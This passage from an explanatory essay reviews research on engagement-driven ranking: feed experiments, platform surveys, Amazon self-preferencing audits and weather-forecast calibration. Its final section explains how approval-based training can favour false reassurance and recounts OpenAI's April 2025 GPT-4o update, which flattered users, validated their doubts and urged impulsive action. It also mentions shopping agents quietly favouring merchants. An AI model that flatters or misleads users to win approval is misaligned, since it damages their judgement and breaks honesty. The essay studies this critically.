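*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes a shorter experiment on X, which supports the idea that the order of political posts affects polarisation. The researchers used a language model to identify posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. During the 2024 campaign, they moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Stray and colleagues put the resulting change in polarisation at 2.1 points on the same 100-point scale.

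Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts most likely to make people dislike their opponents, so it isn't surprising that this effect was somewhat larger than 1.5 points. Ten days is too short to show whether the change lasts, but six months of testing different changes on three platforms produced an effect of the same order of magnitude. Together, the results make a small effect fairly believable.

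Bluesky lets anyone build a feed, so researchers could write the whole algorithm themselves. William Brady and colleagues gave each of 2,000 American users one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of the most extreme and prolific accounts. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that, compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it.

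People on the engagement feed came to think that people in their network were more hostile to the other party, and they judged less accurately what those people thought of toxic posts. A feed can mislead users about others in their network without changing the users' own beliefs. After the election, people with the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady argues that the supposed trade-off between removing divisive posts and keeping users "may be overstated".

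### What the alternatives cost in engagement

In 2020, volunteers with a chronological Facebook feed spent about 21% less time on Facebook than volunteers with the usual feed. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics, the chronological group spent 37% more time there than the average American user, and the other group spent 73% more (1.37/1.73 ≈ 0.79). The drop was smaller than TipTop's 35% loss with a random feed in India, as one would expect, since people at least choose the accounts in a chronological feed.

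The loss of engagement was much harder to detect on X. Switching the ranking on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, but switching it off lowered the index by only 0.06, which was not statistically significant. People moved off the ranked feed may have kept some of its benefit because they still followed accounts they had found through it. The index is also a cruder measure than Facebook's logs because it relies on people's reports of their own use.

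The changes that Stray and colleagues tested cost far less than a fifth of users' time on average, and on X most of them seem to have increased it. These are the effects in minutes a day, again with an asterisk for significance at the 5% level:

| Algorithm | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
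| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Average use | 5.5 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

The paper's headline figures for all five algorithms (−0.37 minutes on Facebook, +0.32 on X and −0.20 on Reddit) probably describe only the two bridging algorithms. The X and Reddit figures match those for the bridging algorithms alone to three decimal places, and the Facebook figure differs by only 0.001. All three are also further from zero than the simple averages of the five rows above (−0.29, +0.13 and −0.12). For the bridging algorithms, they amount to about 7% less time on Facebook, 11% more on X and 11% less on Reddit.

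An increase in time spent on X is surprising if X already ranks posts to maximise use. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's ranking is not necessarily the best possible even for its own business. Another possible explanation is that X's formula adds up predicted actions such as replies, so it doesn't necessarily maximise time spent. But the bridging algorithms also raised the number of likes, shares and similar actions on X by about 0.4 a day, from an average of 2, and the formula makes that increase harder to explain.

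These results warrant caution because "Challenging Stereotypes" and "Diverse Approval" both replace political posts with others vetted by a language model, yet one appears to add a third of a minute on X and the other to remove half a minute. Daily use also varies widely from person to person, with a standard deviation of nearly 20 minutes on X. It is safer to conclude that the loss of desktop time was small than that kinder feeds make X more engaging. The extension could not measure whether people made up the difference on their phones.

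Piccardi and colleagues' experiment produced similar evidence. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave slightly fewer likes. But Milli and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the work, say that liking and sharing did not fall.

The Bluesky result is weaker evidence than it appears that platforms can adopt a less divisive feed without losing activity. According to Northwestern University, the engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared compared with the other two. The less divisive feed therefore caused no measurable loss of activity, but it was compared with an engagement feed that had produced no measurable gain. A platform would find it harder to give up a commercial algorithm that does raise use.

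The clearest evidence of a trade-off comes from removing toxic posts altogether. In *Toxic content and user engagement on social media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to hide such posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Users spent less time on the sites and saw fewer ads, and their own posts became less toxic. The other experiments mostly reordered posts or replaced them, which may be why they reduced engagement so little.

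Less time on a site is a loss to the operator but not necessarily to the user. A survey experiment, also by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, suggested that toxic posts attract people partly by making them curious. People may open a nasty argument to find out what it is about and be no better off for reading it.

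## What users say they want when they are asked

Time spent on a site may be a poor guide to what people get out of it, so some researchers ask them directly. Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about individual tweets. Other researchers have asked young adults to build a whole news feed, and have asked students how much they would pay to be rid of a platform. Companies also survey their users and use the answers in ranking.

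### Feeds built by hand

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who got news from social media. Each participant picked one of three fictional people, such as an undecided 18-year-old, and named the values that should guide that person's feed. Participants then ranked or discarded 15 real Facebook posts from sources of very mixed quality. For comparison, the researchers ranked the same posts by their engagement on Facebook.

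The researchers compared the feeds using rank-biased overlap, which measures how much two lists agree and gives most weight to the top places. By chance alone, two random lists of five from the same 15 posts share 1.7 posts on average. The participants' feeds overlapped with the engagement feed less than random feeds did, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Participants therefore tended to push down the posts that had drawn the most engagement, rather than just ignoring popularity. They also tended to put trustworthy sources near the top.

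Four of the 20 produced something closer to the engagement feed. Two reasoned as a company would and tried to hold the reader's attention. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but did not know which outlets were reliable. People can therefore fail to get what they say they want because they can't recognise it.

The sample is tiny, and the way the researchers chose it makes the gap look larger. In an earlier survey, people had one minute to react to eight posts in a mock feed. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to how much of each kind they wanted to see. The researchers interviewed only people who had engaged with a low-quality kind of post and then given that kind one coin or none. An even split gives each post 1.25 coins, so one coin is hardly a rejection. Of the 38 people who got that far, 34 qualified. Because they were designing a feed for someone else,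 participants may also have picked what they thought other people ought to read. The engagement feed was also the same for everyone, whereas a commercial feed is personalised.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on people's own X feeds, with 141 and 250 participants. A language model scored posts for 19 basic values, such as caring and achievement, and software re-ranked each feed by the weight its owner gave to each value. Across 188 re-ranked feeds, the average rank correlation with X's order was 0.06, so the two orders agreed on about 53% of pairs of posts. The orders were close to unrelated, whereas Kim and colleagues found that they were opposed. Participants could tell the re-ranked feed from the original without labels, although this does not show that they preferred it. Telling the feeds apart became harder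 when participants adjusted several values at once.

### Using a platform and wishing it away

In the summer of 2023, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured how much 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users at American colleges would have to be paid to give up their accounts for four weeks (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2025). Each student chose repeatedly between keeping the account and giving it up for various sums, until the researchers knew the lowest sum the student would accept to within $20.

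A computer would then draw an offer at random. If the offer was above a student's price and the student was selected for the study, the student would receive the full offer for leaving. This gave students a reason to be honest, because naming an inflated price couldn't raise the payment and could only make them miss an offer they would have accepted.

The researchers repeated the exercise for two larger changes, which they said they would carry out only if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at the university. In one, they would also offer the other participating students money to leave. In the other, a randomly chosen student would decide whether everyone taking part left together. These are the average answers from users:

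| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only this student leaves | Must receive $55 | Must receive $47 |
| This student leaves after the others have had offers to leave | Must receive $39 | Must receive $37 |
| All participating students leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Bursztyn and colleagues found that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay something for everyone to leave.

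These answers are consistent if being the only one left out is worse than having no platform at all. If a campus without TikTok has a value of 0, the average user is at −24 when everyone uses it. Being the only one to quit would lower that by another 55, to −79, so the user is better off staying. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, reports that among users who wished the platform did not exist, 40% of those on TikTok and 76% of those on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

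This weakens users' protection in Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model, where they lose nothing by staying away. If staying away leaves a user $79 worse off, a platform can do that user a lot of harm before they leave. It can also keep users by making absence more unpleasant instead of improving the service. None of this depends on ranking, so a chronological Instagram could also be a trap.

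The students might have disliked technology companies or other people's phone habits. To check that the method itself did not produce negative values, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps. The average value of having the apps stayed clearly positive, and only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without them.

Selection bias is a more serious problem. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed.

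The answers also depended on the form of the question. When the researchers asked TikTok users directly, 33% preferred a world without it, while 60% would pay to remove it from campus. For Instagram, the direct question gave the higher figure, 57% compared with 46% in the payment exercise. The answers need not match, because the direct question was about a permanent, worldwide change and the payment exercise was about four weeks on one campus. The exact share is uncertain, but at least 33% of users preferred to be without each platform by either method, which is enough to show that heavy use doesn't prove a benefit.

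### Signals other than engagement

A company cannot ask users about every post, so it asks about a small sample, trains a model to predict the answers, and adds the predictions to the ranking score. A predicted "yes, this was worth my time" then counts toward a post's score much as a predicted like does in X's formula.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop where people from seven large platforms shared their experience. Five of the platforms already used surveys about individual posts. One reported that its predictions of people's answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with their actual answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation. Several participants had trouble getting any answer except the top two marks on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet,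 and YouTube had tried to address this with options that went up to "absolutely outstanding".

Platforms also score posts for quality, using signs such as clickbait that are the same for every viewer. Facebook removed some of these scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, the group saw about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active than they were. When YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks and had recovered by three months. As with Google's ads, a short test would have favoured the worse option.

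On most platforms, at most a few per cent of users touch controls such as "see less like this", but their choices can still be informative. When Facebook used clicks on the small "X" that hides a post to predict what people would dislike, its "worth your time" measure rose by 3.3%.

In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers kept users coming back, though companies have since published some. Their participants also agreed that ranking changes seldom affected general satisfaction or well-being enough for an experiment to detect.

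*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The system asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and under 2% of those questions get a click. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, so in ordinary training, data about watching and liking would far outweigh the answers. Kuaishou's engineers built a separate part of the model for the answers, then trained the main ranker to rank videos that people called satisfying above ones they did not.

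In a seven-day live test on two parts of the app, watch time rose by about 0.5% in both. "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and "dissatisfied" ones fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. The survey question appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so people who skip at once never answer it. The test also measured satisfaction with the same question that the engineers had used for training.

Facebook asks users of Reels, its short-video feed, how well a video matches their interests, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Meta reports that using the answers increased engagement, retention and satisfaction in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026).

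### A question about coming back

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta (2026) asked people how likely they were "to return to [Platform] to view more posts like this". The question appeared after randomly chosen videos, including ones people had skipped, and drew 63,708 answers in 18 countries. The researchers asked separate samples either whether the video matched their interests or whether it was worth their time.

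The researchers then tried to predict who would watch videos on the platform the next day. Their basic model used 28 days of past behaviour, activity on the same day, and details of the user and the video.

| Information used | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 76.0% |
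| Plus match with interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| Plus worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |

It is not very surprising that users' answers about whether they will return predict whether they do. The last row matters more for welfare, because "worth your time" comes closest of the three questions to asking whether the user benefited, and it added nothing to the forecast. Either the question was too blunt, as the workshop participants would suspect, or people return for reasons other than having spent their time well. For example, a student who fears missing out could truthfully say they are "very likely" to return to an app they wish did not exist.

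To use the survey in ranking, Meta trained a simple model to estimate *p*, the chance that a given user would answer "likely" or "very likely" about a given video. The model learned only from people who gave a definite answer either way. The final score is:

- the old score plus a fixed bonus, if *p* is above 0.76;
- the old score minus a penalty proportional to (0.38 − *p*), if *p* is below 0.38;
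- the old score, if *p* is in between.

Suppose the bonus is 0.05 and the penalty is half the shortfall. A video with a *p* of 0.80 gains 0.05, one with 0.50 is unchanged, and one with 0.18 loses 0.10. Meta set the upper threshold so that 80% of the predictions above it would be right. For the lower threshold, it aimed for 60% of the predictions below it to be right, so many penalties will be mistaken.

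Meta tested the new ranking for 14 days:

| Measure | Change | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| "Not interested" responses | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

The gain in visits is three per 10,000, only just distinguishable from zero. The fall in complaints is much larger and more convincing. However, the model that predicts survey answers also uses signs of past negative feedback. The test compared the new ranking only with the old one, so it cannot show how much of the improvement could have come from giving complaints more weight, without a survey.

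Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day returns and a 14-day test do not establish lasting value to users. Their survey better predicts what the operator wants. It helps users to the extent that they return for things they are glad to have seen.

### Whether words are truer than clicks

A sceptic can object that surveys are also a flawed measure of what users want. Hardly anyone answers them, and those who do may be unusual. People like to appear serious, so they say they want science stories but then open gossip. They are also bad at predicting what they will want later. An operator can also choose a question that suits its purposes. According to Cunningham and colleagues, former Facebook employees have said that the company picked "good for the world" as a survey question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

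Some of these objections are easier to answer than others. Meta gave more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond, which corrects for differences in age or activity but not for differences it cannot measure. Clicks have a similar bias, because a small group of very active users produces most of them. Surveys can at least be sent to a random sample. People's answers about whether they would return predicted this better than a detailed record of their behaviour did, but their ability to forecast what they will do tomorrow is a poor guide to whether they know what would be good for them over a year.

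People may also give answers that make them look good, which is harder to rule out. Partly for this reason, Kim and colleagues had participants build feeds for fictional people. They argue that answers given after reflection are closer to what people want than quick reactions are, but this assumes that reflective answers are more trustworthy, which is the point in dispute.

Choices with consequences are better evidence than what people say they want. The students in the platform experiment had money at stake, and the smartphone users in *Digital Addiction* chose to limit their own apps. Both sets of choices contradict what hours of use seem to show. The strongest case against engagement data is therefore that people choose differently when they decide in advance, or when they can decide for everyone at once.

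Surveys can also be useful even if they reflect what users want no better than clicks do. A ranker that uses both can do better than one that uses either alone if their errors have different causes. Bakhshi and colleagues found that survey answers about returning shared little information with likes, comments and other engagement signals.

An experiment could distinguish between the two views more directly. Researchers could give people an engagement-ranked feed and a feed ranked by their stated preferences, each for several months and in random order, then offer them real money to give up one or the other. If people had stated their preferences mostly to make a good impression, they would demand more money to give up the engagement-ranked feed, especially if they chose in private. If engagement mostly reflected impulse, they would demand more to give up the feed based on their stated preferences,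 even if they had spent less time on it. In that case, they should also choose differently when picking tomorrow's feed than when picking what to watch right now.

Even that experiment would not capture the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, because each person would be choosing a feed while everyone else stayed on the platform. A student who would pay to have everyone on campus leave Instagram might still want the feed that made it easiest to keep up with friends.

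## Observed bias in shopping and travel rankings and in weather forecasts

Anyone can look up what a shop puts at the top of its search results, or check a weather forecast against the weather, without having to survey people. Economists have used search rankings to look for signs that Amazon and hotel-booking sites, which often earn more from one item than from another, steer customers.

### How an outsider looks for steering

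Researchers usually collect many search results and record each product's position, price, star rating and other visible features. They then use a regression to estimate how much higher the operator's own products rank than other products with the same recorded features. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, call this "conditioning on observables".

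The weakness of this method is that the shop knows more than the auditor. Suppose the shop's own pack of batteries and a rival's both cost $10 and have 4.5 stars, but buyers return 2% of the shop's packs and 6% of the rival's. A shop that cared only about its customers would put its own pack first. The auditor, who can't see returns, would count this as steering.

Reimers and Waldfogel simulated shops with 50 products each to test a method for detecting bias in how shops rank their own products. The shop's own products had an average position of 14 both in an unbiased shop where they had a large hidden advantage and in a heavily biased shop where they had none. Across all the simulated shops, the method correctly identified whether a shop was biased, and in which direction, 78% of the time. For unbiased shops, it was right only 13% of the time.

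Auditors sometimes add sales to the regression as a proxy for quality they can't measure, but this can hide a shop's favouring of its own products. Suppose a shop moves its own kettle from tenth place to third, which doubles the kettle's sales from 50 to 100 a day. An auditor who compares it with rival kettles that also sell 100 a day and rank around third will find no bias.

Another test compares how well products sell once the shop has ranked them. If rival products in fifth place sell 100 a day and the shop's own products in fifth place sell 70 at similar prices, the shop has probably ranked its own too high. This test was right in 98% of the simulations, and the only biases it missed were small. But it needs sales figures, which shops seldom release. When Reimers and Waldfogel tried both tests on real rankings from Amazon's ebook deals, Expedia and Spotify, the results sometimes conflicted.

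### Amazon's search results

For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay used a browser extension to collect 228,281 results from 3,019 searches by 184 frequent Amazon shoppers in the US in 2022. Amazon's own brands, such as Amazon Basics, ranked 6.2 positions higher than other products in the same search, partly because they were cheaper and had more reviews. After controls for price, reviews, delivery speed and how well the product's title matched the search, the gap was 3.8 positions. Sponsored products, by comparison, ranked about 6.6 positions higher.

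Well-known brands such as Duracell and Heinz had no significant advantage with the same controls, so name recognition probably does not explain the gap. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that click and purchase rates, which they could not see, might justify the gap.

Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, found almost no favouritism by Amazon in Germany, France and the UK. They used more than a million daily observations to measure how visible each product was across all of Amazon's unsponsored search results. When Amazon replaced another company as a product's default seller, the product became more visible in only one of eight samples, by 4.9%. Amazon Basics products were 46–50% less visible than similar products from rivals. The default-seller comparison controlled for sales rank, so, for the reason given above, it could have missed some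 steering.

Because these results differ so much, a change over time is more informative than the size of the gap at any one time. Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny*, ran 100 common searches every week on 22 of Amazon's national sites from June 2023 to March 2024. After simple controls, Amazon's own brands at first ranked about 30 positions higher than other products. This is much more than 3.8, but Waldfogel's lists were about twice as long on average, and the searches and controls were different. In October 2023, the advantage fell to about 20 positions.

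The quality of Amazon's products is unlikely to have changed worldwide within a few weeks, and other major brands kept their positions. An earlier version of the paper, *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, compared Amazon with 142 other brands. Amazon had the largest advantage before the change and was still in the 98th percentile afterwards.

#### European rules and Amazon's denial

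The European Union's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms, which it calls "gatekeepers", from ranking their own products more favourably than similar products from other companies. The EU named Amazon a gatekeeper on 6 September 2023 and gave it until March 2024 to comply. Also in September 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon, alleging among other things that it biased its search results. Amazon's own brands then lost ground in the EU, the US and elsewhere, so the effects of the European law and the American lawsuit cannot be distinguished by their timing.

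In a compliance report from March 2024, Amazon stated that its ranking models do not factor in whether a product is its own, and that it would not risk customers' trust by favouring itself. Waldfogel points out that if the rankings were neutral by then, the rankings before October 2023, which were more favourable to Amazon's products, were not neutral.

The risk of losing customers' trust also seems to be a weak restraint on platforms. In a survey by Jürgensmeier and Skiera, most consumers already believed that Amazon favoured its own products, and most said that proof of it would not change how they shopped there. People who have not faced that situation may be wrong about what they would do.

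### What happens when Amazon runs out of stock

Amazon also sells other companies' brands, often competing with independent sellers of the same item. It keeps about 15% of the price as commission when an independent seller makes the sale, and earns the retail profit when it makes the sale itself. Chen and Tsai (2021), in *Steering via Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied whether this affects the "Frequently Bought Together" box, which suggests up to two products to go with the one on the page.

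Chen and Tsai checked the recommendations for 6.7 million products five times, usually about ten days apart. At the same price and popularity, products that Amazon sold were 23.6% more likely to be recommended. Those products may have differed from the others in ways besides price and popularity, so Chen and Tsai also looked at products that Amazon ran out of while independent sellers still had them. When Amazon ran out, the same product's chance of being recommended fell by 8 percentage points. A 20% change in its price or popularity would have changed that chance by only 0.3 points.

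This design rules out hidden differences between products but not between sellers. For example, shoppers might prefer to buy from Amazon because they trust its delivery. But Amazon's products also had an advantage over products that independent sellers offered and Amazon stored and shipped. And when an independent seller started or stopped offering a product, the product's recommendations did not change significantly.

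Chen and Tsai also found that recommendations for products Amazon sold were less effective at generating sales than recommendations for other products. If Amazon had recommended the products it sold only because they suited shoppers, those recommendations should have worked at least as well. This is some of the best observational evidence of steering because it shows both a change in Amazon's financial interest and less effective recommendations.

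*What's in the Box?* compares another of Amazon's boxes, "Similar item to consider", across two countries. On pages for Amazon Basics products, the US site often suggests a rival's product, while the Canadian site systematically omits these suggestions. Rival products that were recommended in the US but not in Canada lost 11% of their sales as a result. The omission therefore hurts rivals, but it hurts shoppers only if they would have been happier with the rival's product.

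### Whether shoppers would gain from a neutral ranking

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, who ran the 2022 browser study, also ran an experiment to test whether shoppers lose out. Their paper, *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (2025), reports on 1,579 American shoppers who chose products in several categories, such as batteries and socks, with a one-in-three chance of receiving one of their choices. A browser extension hid all of Amazon's own brands from some participants and hid random products from others.

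Hiding some products moved the others up the page, so the researchers could separate the effect of position from that of quality not captured by a product's visible features. Suppose Amazon ranks a pack of batteries fifth, but the extension hides two products above it, so the shopper sees it third. If the shopper is now more likely to choose it, the higher position is the reason. Any remaining link between Amazon's original ranking and shoppers' choices reflects this other quality. Position and quality beyond the visible features each accounted for about half of the relationship between a product's rank and its appeal.

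Amazon's brands ranked about 4 positions higher than products with the same visible features. The gap fell to about 2 positions when the researchers also accounted for hidden quality, so quality explained roughly half of the apparent favouritism, on average.

The researchers then used a model of shoppers' choices to estimate the effect of moving Amazon's brands down 4 positions. Consumer surplus fell by 0.33%, because shoppers who particularly like Amazon's brands lost more from having to look further down the page than other shoppers gained. Removing the brands altogether reduced consumer surplus by 5.5%, or 18 cents per search.

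These estimates depend on the model, including an assumption about how strongly shoppers respond to price. They also leave out long-run effects, such as rivals deciding not to develop new products. One of the three researchers joined Amazon in August 2025, after the team had completed the work. Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that every ranking advantage harms shoppers.

### Hotels that are cheaper elsewhere

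A booking site earns nothing when a traveller finds a hotel there and then books it more cheaply on the hotel's own website. *Rankings of Online Travel Agents, Channel Pricing, and Consumer Protection* (Hunold, Kesler and Laitenberger, 2020) found that hotels ranked worse on booking sites when they charged less elsewhere. The paper suggests that the sites use their rankings to discourage hotels from undercutting them.

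Suppose a room costs $100 on a booking site that takes a 15% commission. The hotel keeps $85, so it would earn $5 more by selling the room for $90 on its own website. If the lower price pushes the hotel down the booking site's results, the lost bookings may outweigh the extra $5 per direct booking, and the hotel will keep its own price at $100. Travellers then have a harder time finding the best-value hotel, and fewer hotels offer a discount anywhere.

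The same pattern could arise even if the site did not intend to punish hotels. If travellers book the cheaper room elsewhere, the site records few bookings for that hotel, and a model that accurately predicts bookings will rank it lower. The site would then be predicting the wrong quantity for the traveller rather than deliberately using the ranking against them. The traveller is worse off in both cases, and it is impossible to tell from the ranking alone which one occurred.

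Ownership may affect hotel rankings too. Jürgensmeier and Skiera cite a 2022 study by Cure and colleagues, which found that price-comparison travel sites prioritised sellers that shared their owner or had other corporate links to them.

Neither result is a direct test of whether a higher commission leads to a higher rank, although a site that earns its money from commission has a reason to favour hotels that pay more. An auditor would need to know the commission rates to distinguish such favouritism from hidden differences in hotel quality.

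### Forecasting too much rain

A rain forecast is easier to audit than a ranking because the forecast cannot change the weather. The forecaster sells the prediction itself, and the viewer decides how to act on it. An auditor can check calibration by grouping days with the same stated chance of rain and counting how many were wet.

*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared the American broadcaster's stated chances of rain with how often it rained at 42 places over 14 months. Forecasts for the next few days were well calibrated when the stated chance was between 40% and 90%. Overall, the broadcaster overstated the chance of rain, especially from April to September, and stated chances below 30% were not well calibrated.

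The bias had not disappeared a few years later. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, analysed almost 13 million forecasts from three providers, made between November 2008 and October 2010. These are The Weather Channel's results for six south-eastern states, for forecasts up to nine days ahead:

| Stated chance of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|
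| 0% | 7% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 30% | 32% |
| 40% | 52% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 60% | 48% |
| 70% | 86% |

In a well-calibrated forecast, the two columns would match. When the stated chance of rain was 20%, it rained slightly less often than that, and in three other regions it rained between 14% and 18% of the time. The average also understates the bias in the forecasts people use most, those for the next five days. In the south-eastern states, a stated 20% was nearly right for forecasts made six to nine days ahead, when it rained 18–21% of the time. For the average to be 17%, it must have rained less than 17% of the time after forecasts for the next five days.

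But the company did not exaggerate every low chance, since it rained on 7% of the days when the stated chance was zero. In the table, it also rained less often when the stated chance was 60% than when it was 50%. This is partly because long-range forecasts were poor. When the company stated a 60% chance nine days ahead, it rained only 40% of the time. The company also had a policy of avoiding 50%, according to a conference paper by Bickel, Floehr and Kim.

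A commercial forecaster has a plausible reason to exaggerate small chances of rain. Viewers who get soaked after hearing that the chance was 5% may blame the forecaster, while those who carry an umbrella on a dry day hardly notice. But the exaggeration can lead viewers to make worse decisions. If getting soaked is ten times as bad for a viewer as carrying an umbrella, the umbrella is worth carrying only when the chance of rain is above 10%. A viewer who hears "20%" when the true chance is 8% will carry it needlessly, and someone planning a wedding may pay for an unnecessary marquee.

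The data fit this explanation but do not prove it. Bickel and colleagues attribute the earlier results to the company's forecasting tools as well as its policies. The National Weather Service, a public agency with no advertising to sell, made the opposite error, understating the chance of rain three days ahead by an average of 6 percentage points. That difference is consistent with the incentive, but the two organisations also differed in other ways. The data end in 2010, and forecasting methods have changed considerably since.

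### What observation can establish without an experiment

Given enough days of data, simple counting can show that a rain forecast is biased. A ranking is harder to judge because it affects the sales that might be used to justify it. The most convincing observational studies of Amazon therefore rely on sudden changes, such as a stockout or the shift in October 2023, when Amazon's incentives changed but the products did not. These studies support the conclusion that ownership affects what Amazon shows. Estimating the harm to shoppers requires random variation in what people see, or detailed data on sales and on how ranking position affects sales.

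Regulators can demand such data. Reimers and Waldfogel note that another European law, the Digital Services Act, lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms. Access to data matters more when the steering happens before the list appears. About three-quarters of the change Waldfogel found came from which of its own products Amazon included in the first 150 results, rather than from the order of the products shown. Haupt (2026), in *The Self Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, expects a similar problem with AI shopping agents, which can favour a merchant by choosing which shops to consider and which pages to open. An auditor who saw only the agent's final suggestions would not know which shops it had ignored.

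## Laboratory tests of language models rewarded for approval or sales

Shopping agents and chatbots run on language models, which first learn to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. A model with only this training makes a poor assistant because it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, so developers train it further on people's reactions to its replies. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of replies and a second model learns to predict which reply they will prefer. Developers then adjust the language model so that its replies get higher predicted ratings.

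This second stage trains the model for approval, so truth counts only as far as raters reward it. Suppose a user asks whether a business plan is sound, and it isn't. Raters approve of a frank reply 60% of the time. They approve of a reassuring but false reply 90% of the time if they miss the error and 10% if they notice it. If they notice it in 30% of cases, they approve of the false reply 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 90% = 66% of the time, so training favours the false reply. It favours the frank reply only if raters notice more than 37.5% of such errors.

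A system that predicted ratings perfectly would still favour the false reply, because its objective leaves out truth, much as the objective in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example leaves out community well-being. Raters' preferences can make this worse. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to uncertain ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

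Developers combine approval with other rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the rewards used to train ChatGPT, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. As in X's ranking formula, the result depends on the weight of each reward.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past chats. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too much. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

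OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Invented scores show how this could happen even if the main signal itself stays the same:

| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total with weights of 70% and 30% | Total with weights of 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

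A shift of ten percentage points in the weights is enough to make the flattering reply the better one to produce.

In OpenAI's tests before release, the update scored well on standard sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they had no measurements to support this because OpenAI did not yet test for sycophancy before a release. The company gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update. The live test used measures such as thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well on it.

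By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see problems with the model's behaviour. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when live tests looked good.

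This is unusually direct evidence, because OpenAI described its own mistake within days. But it called its explanation an early assessment, and it had made several changes at once, so its account does not show how much of the flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

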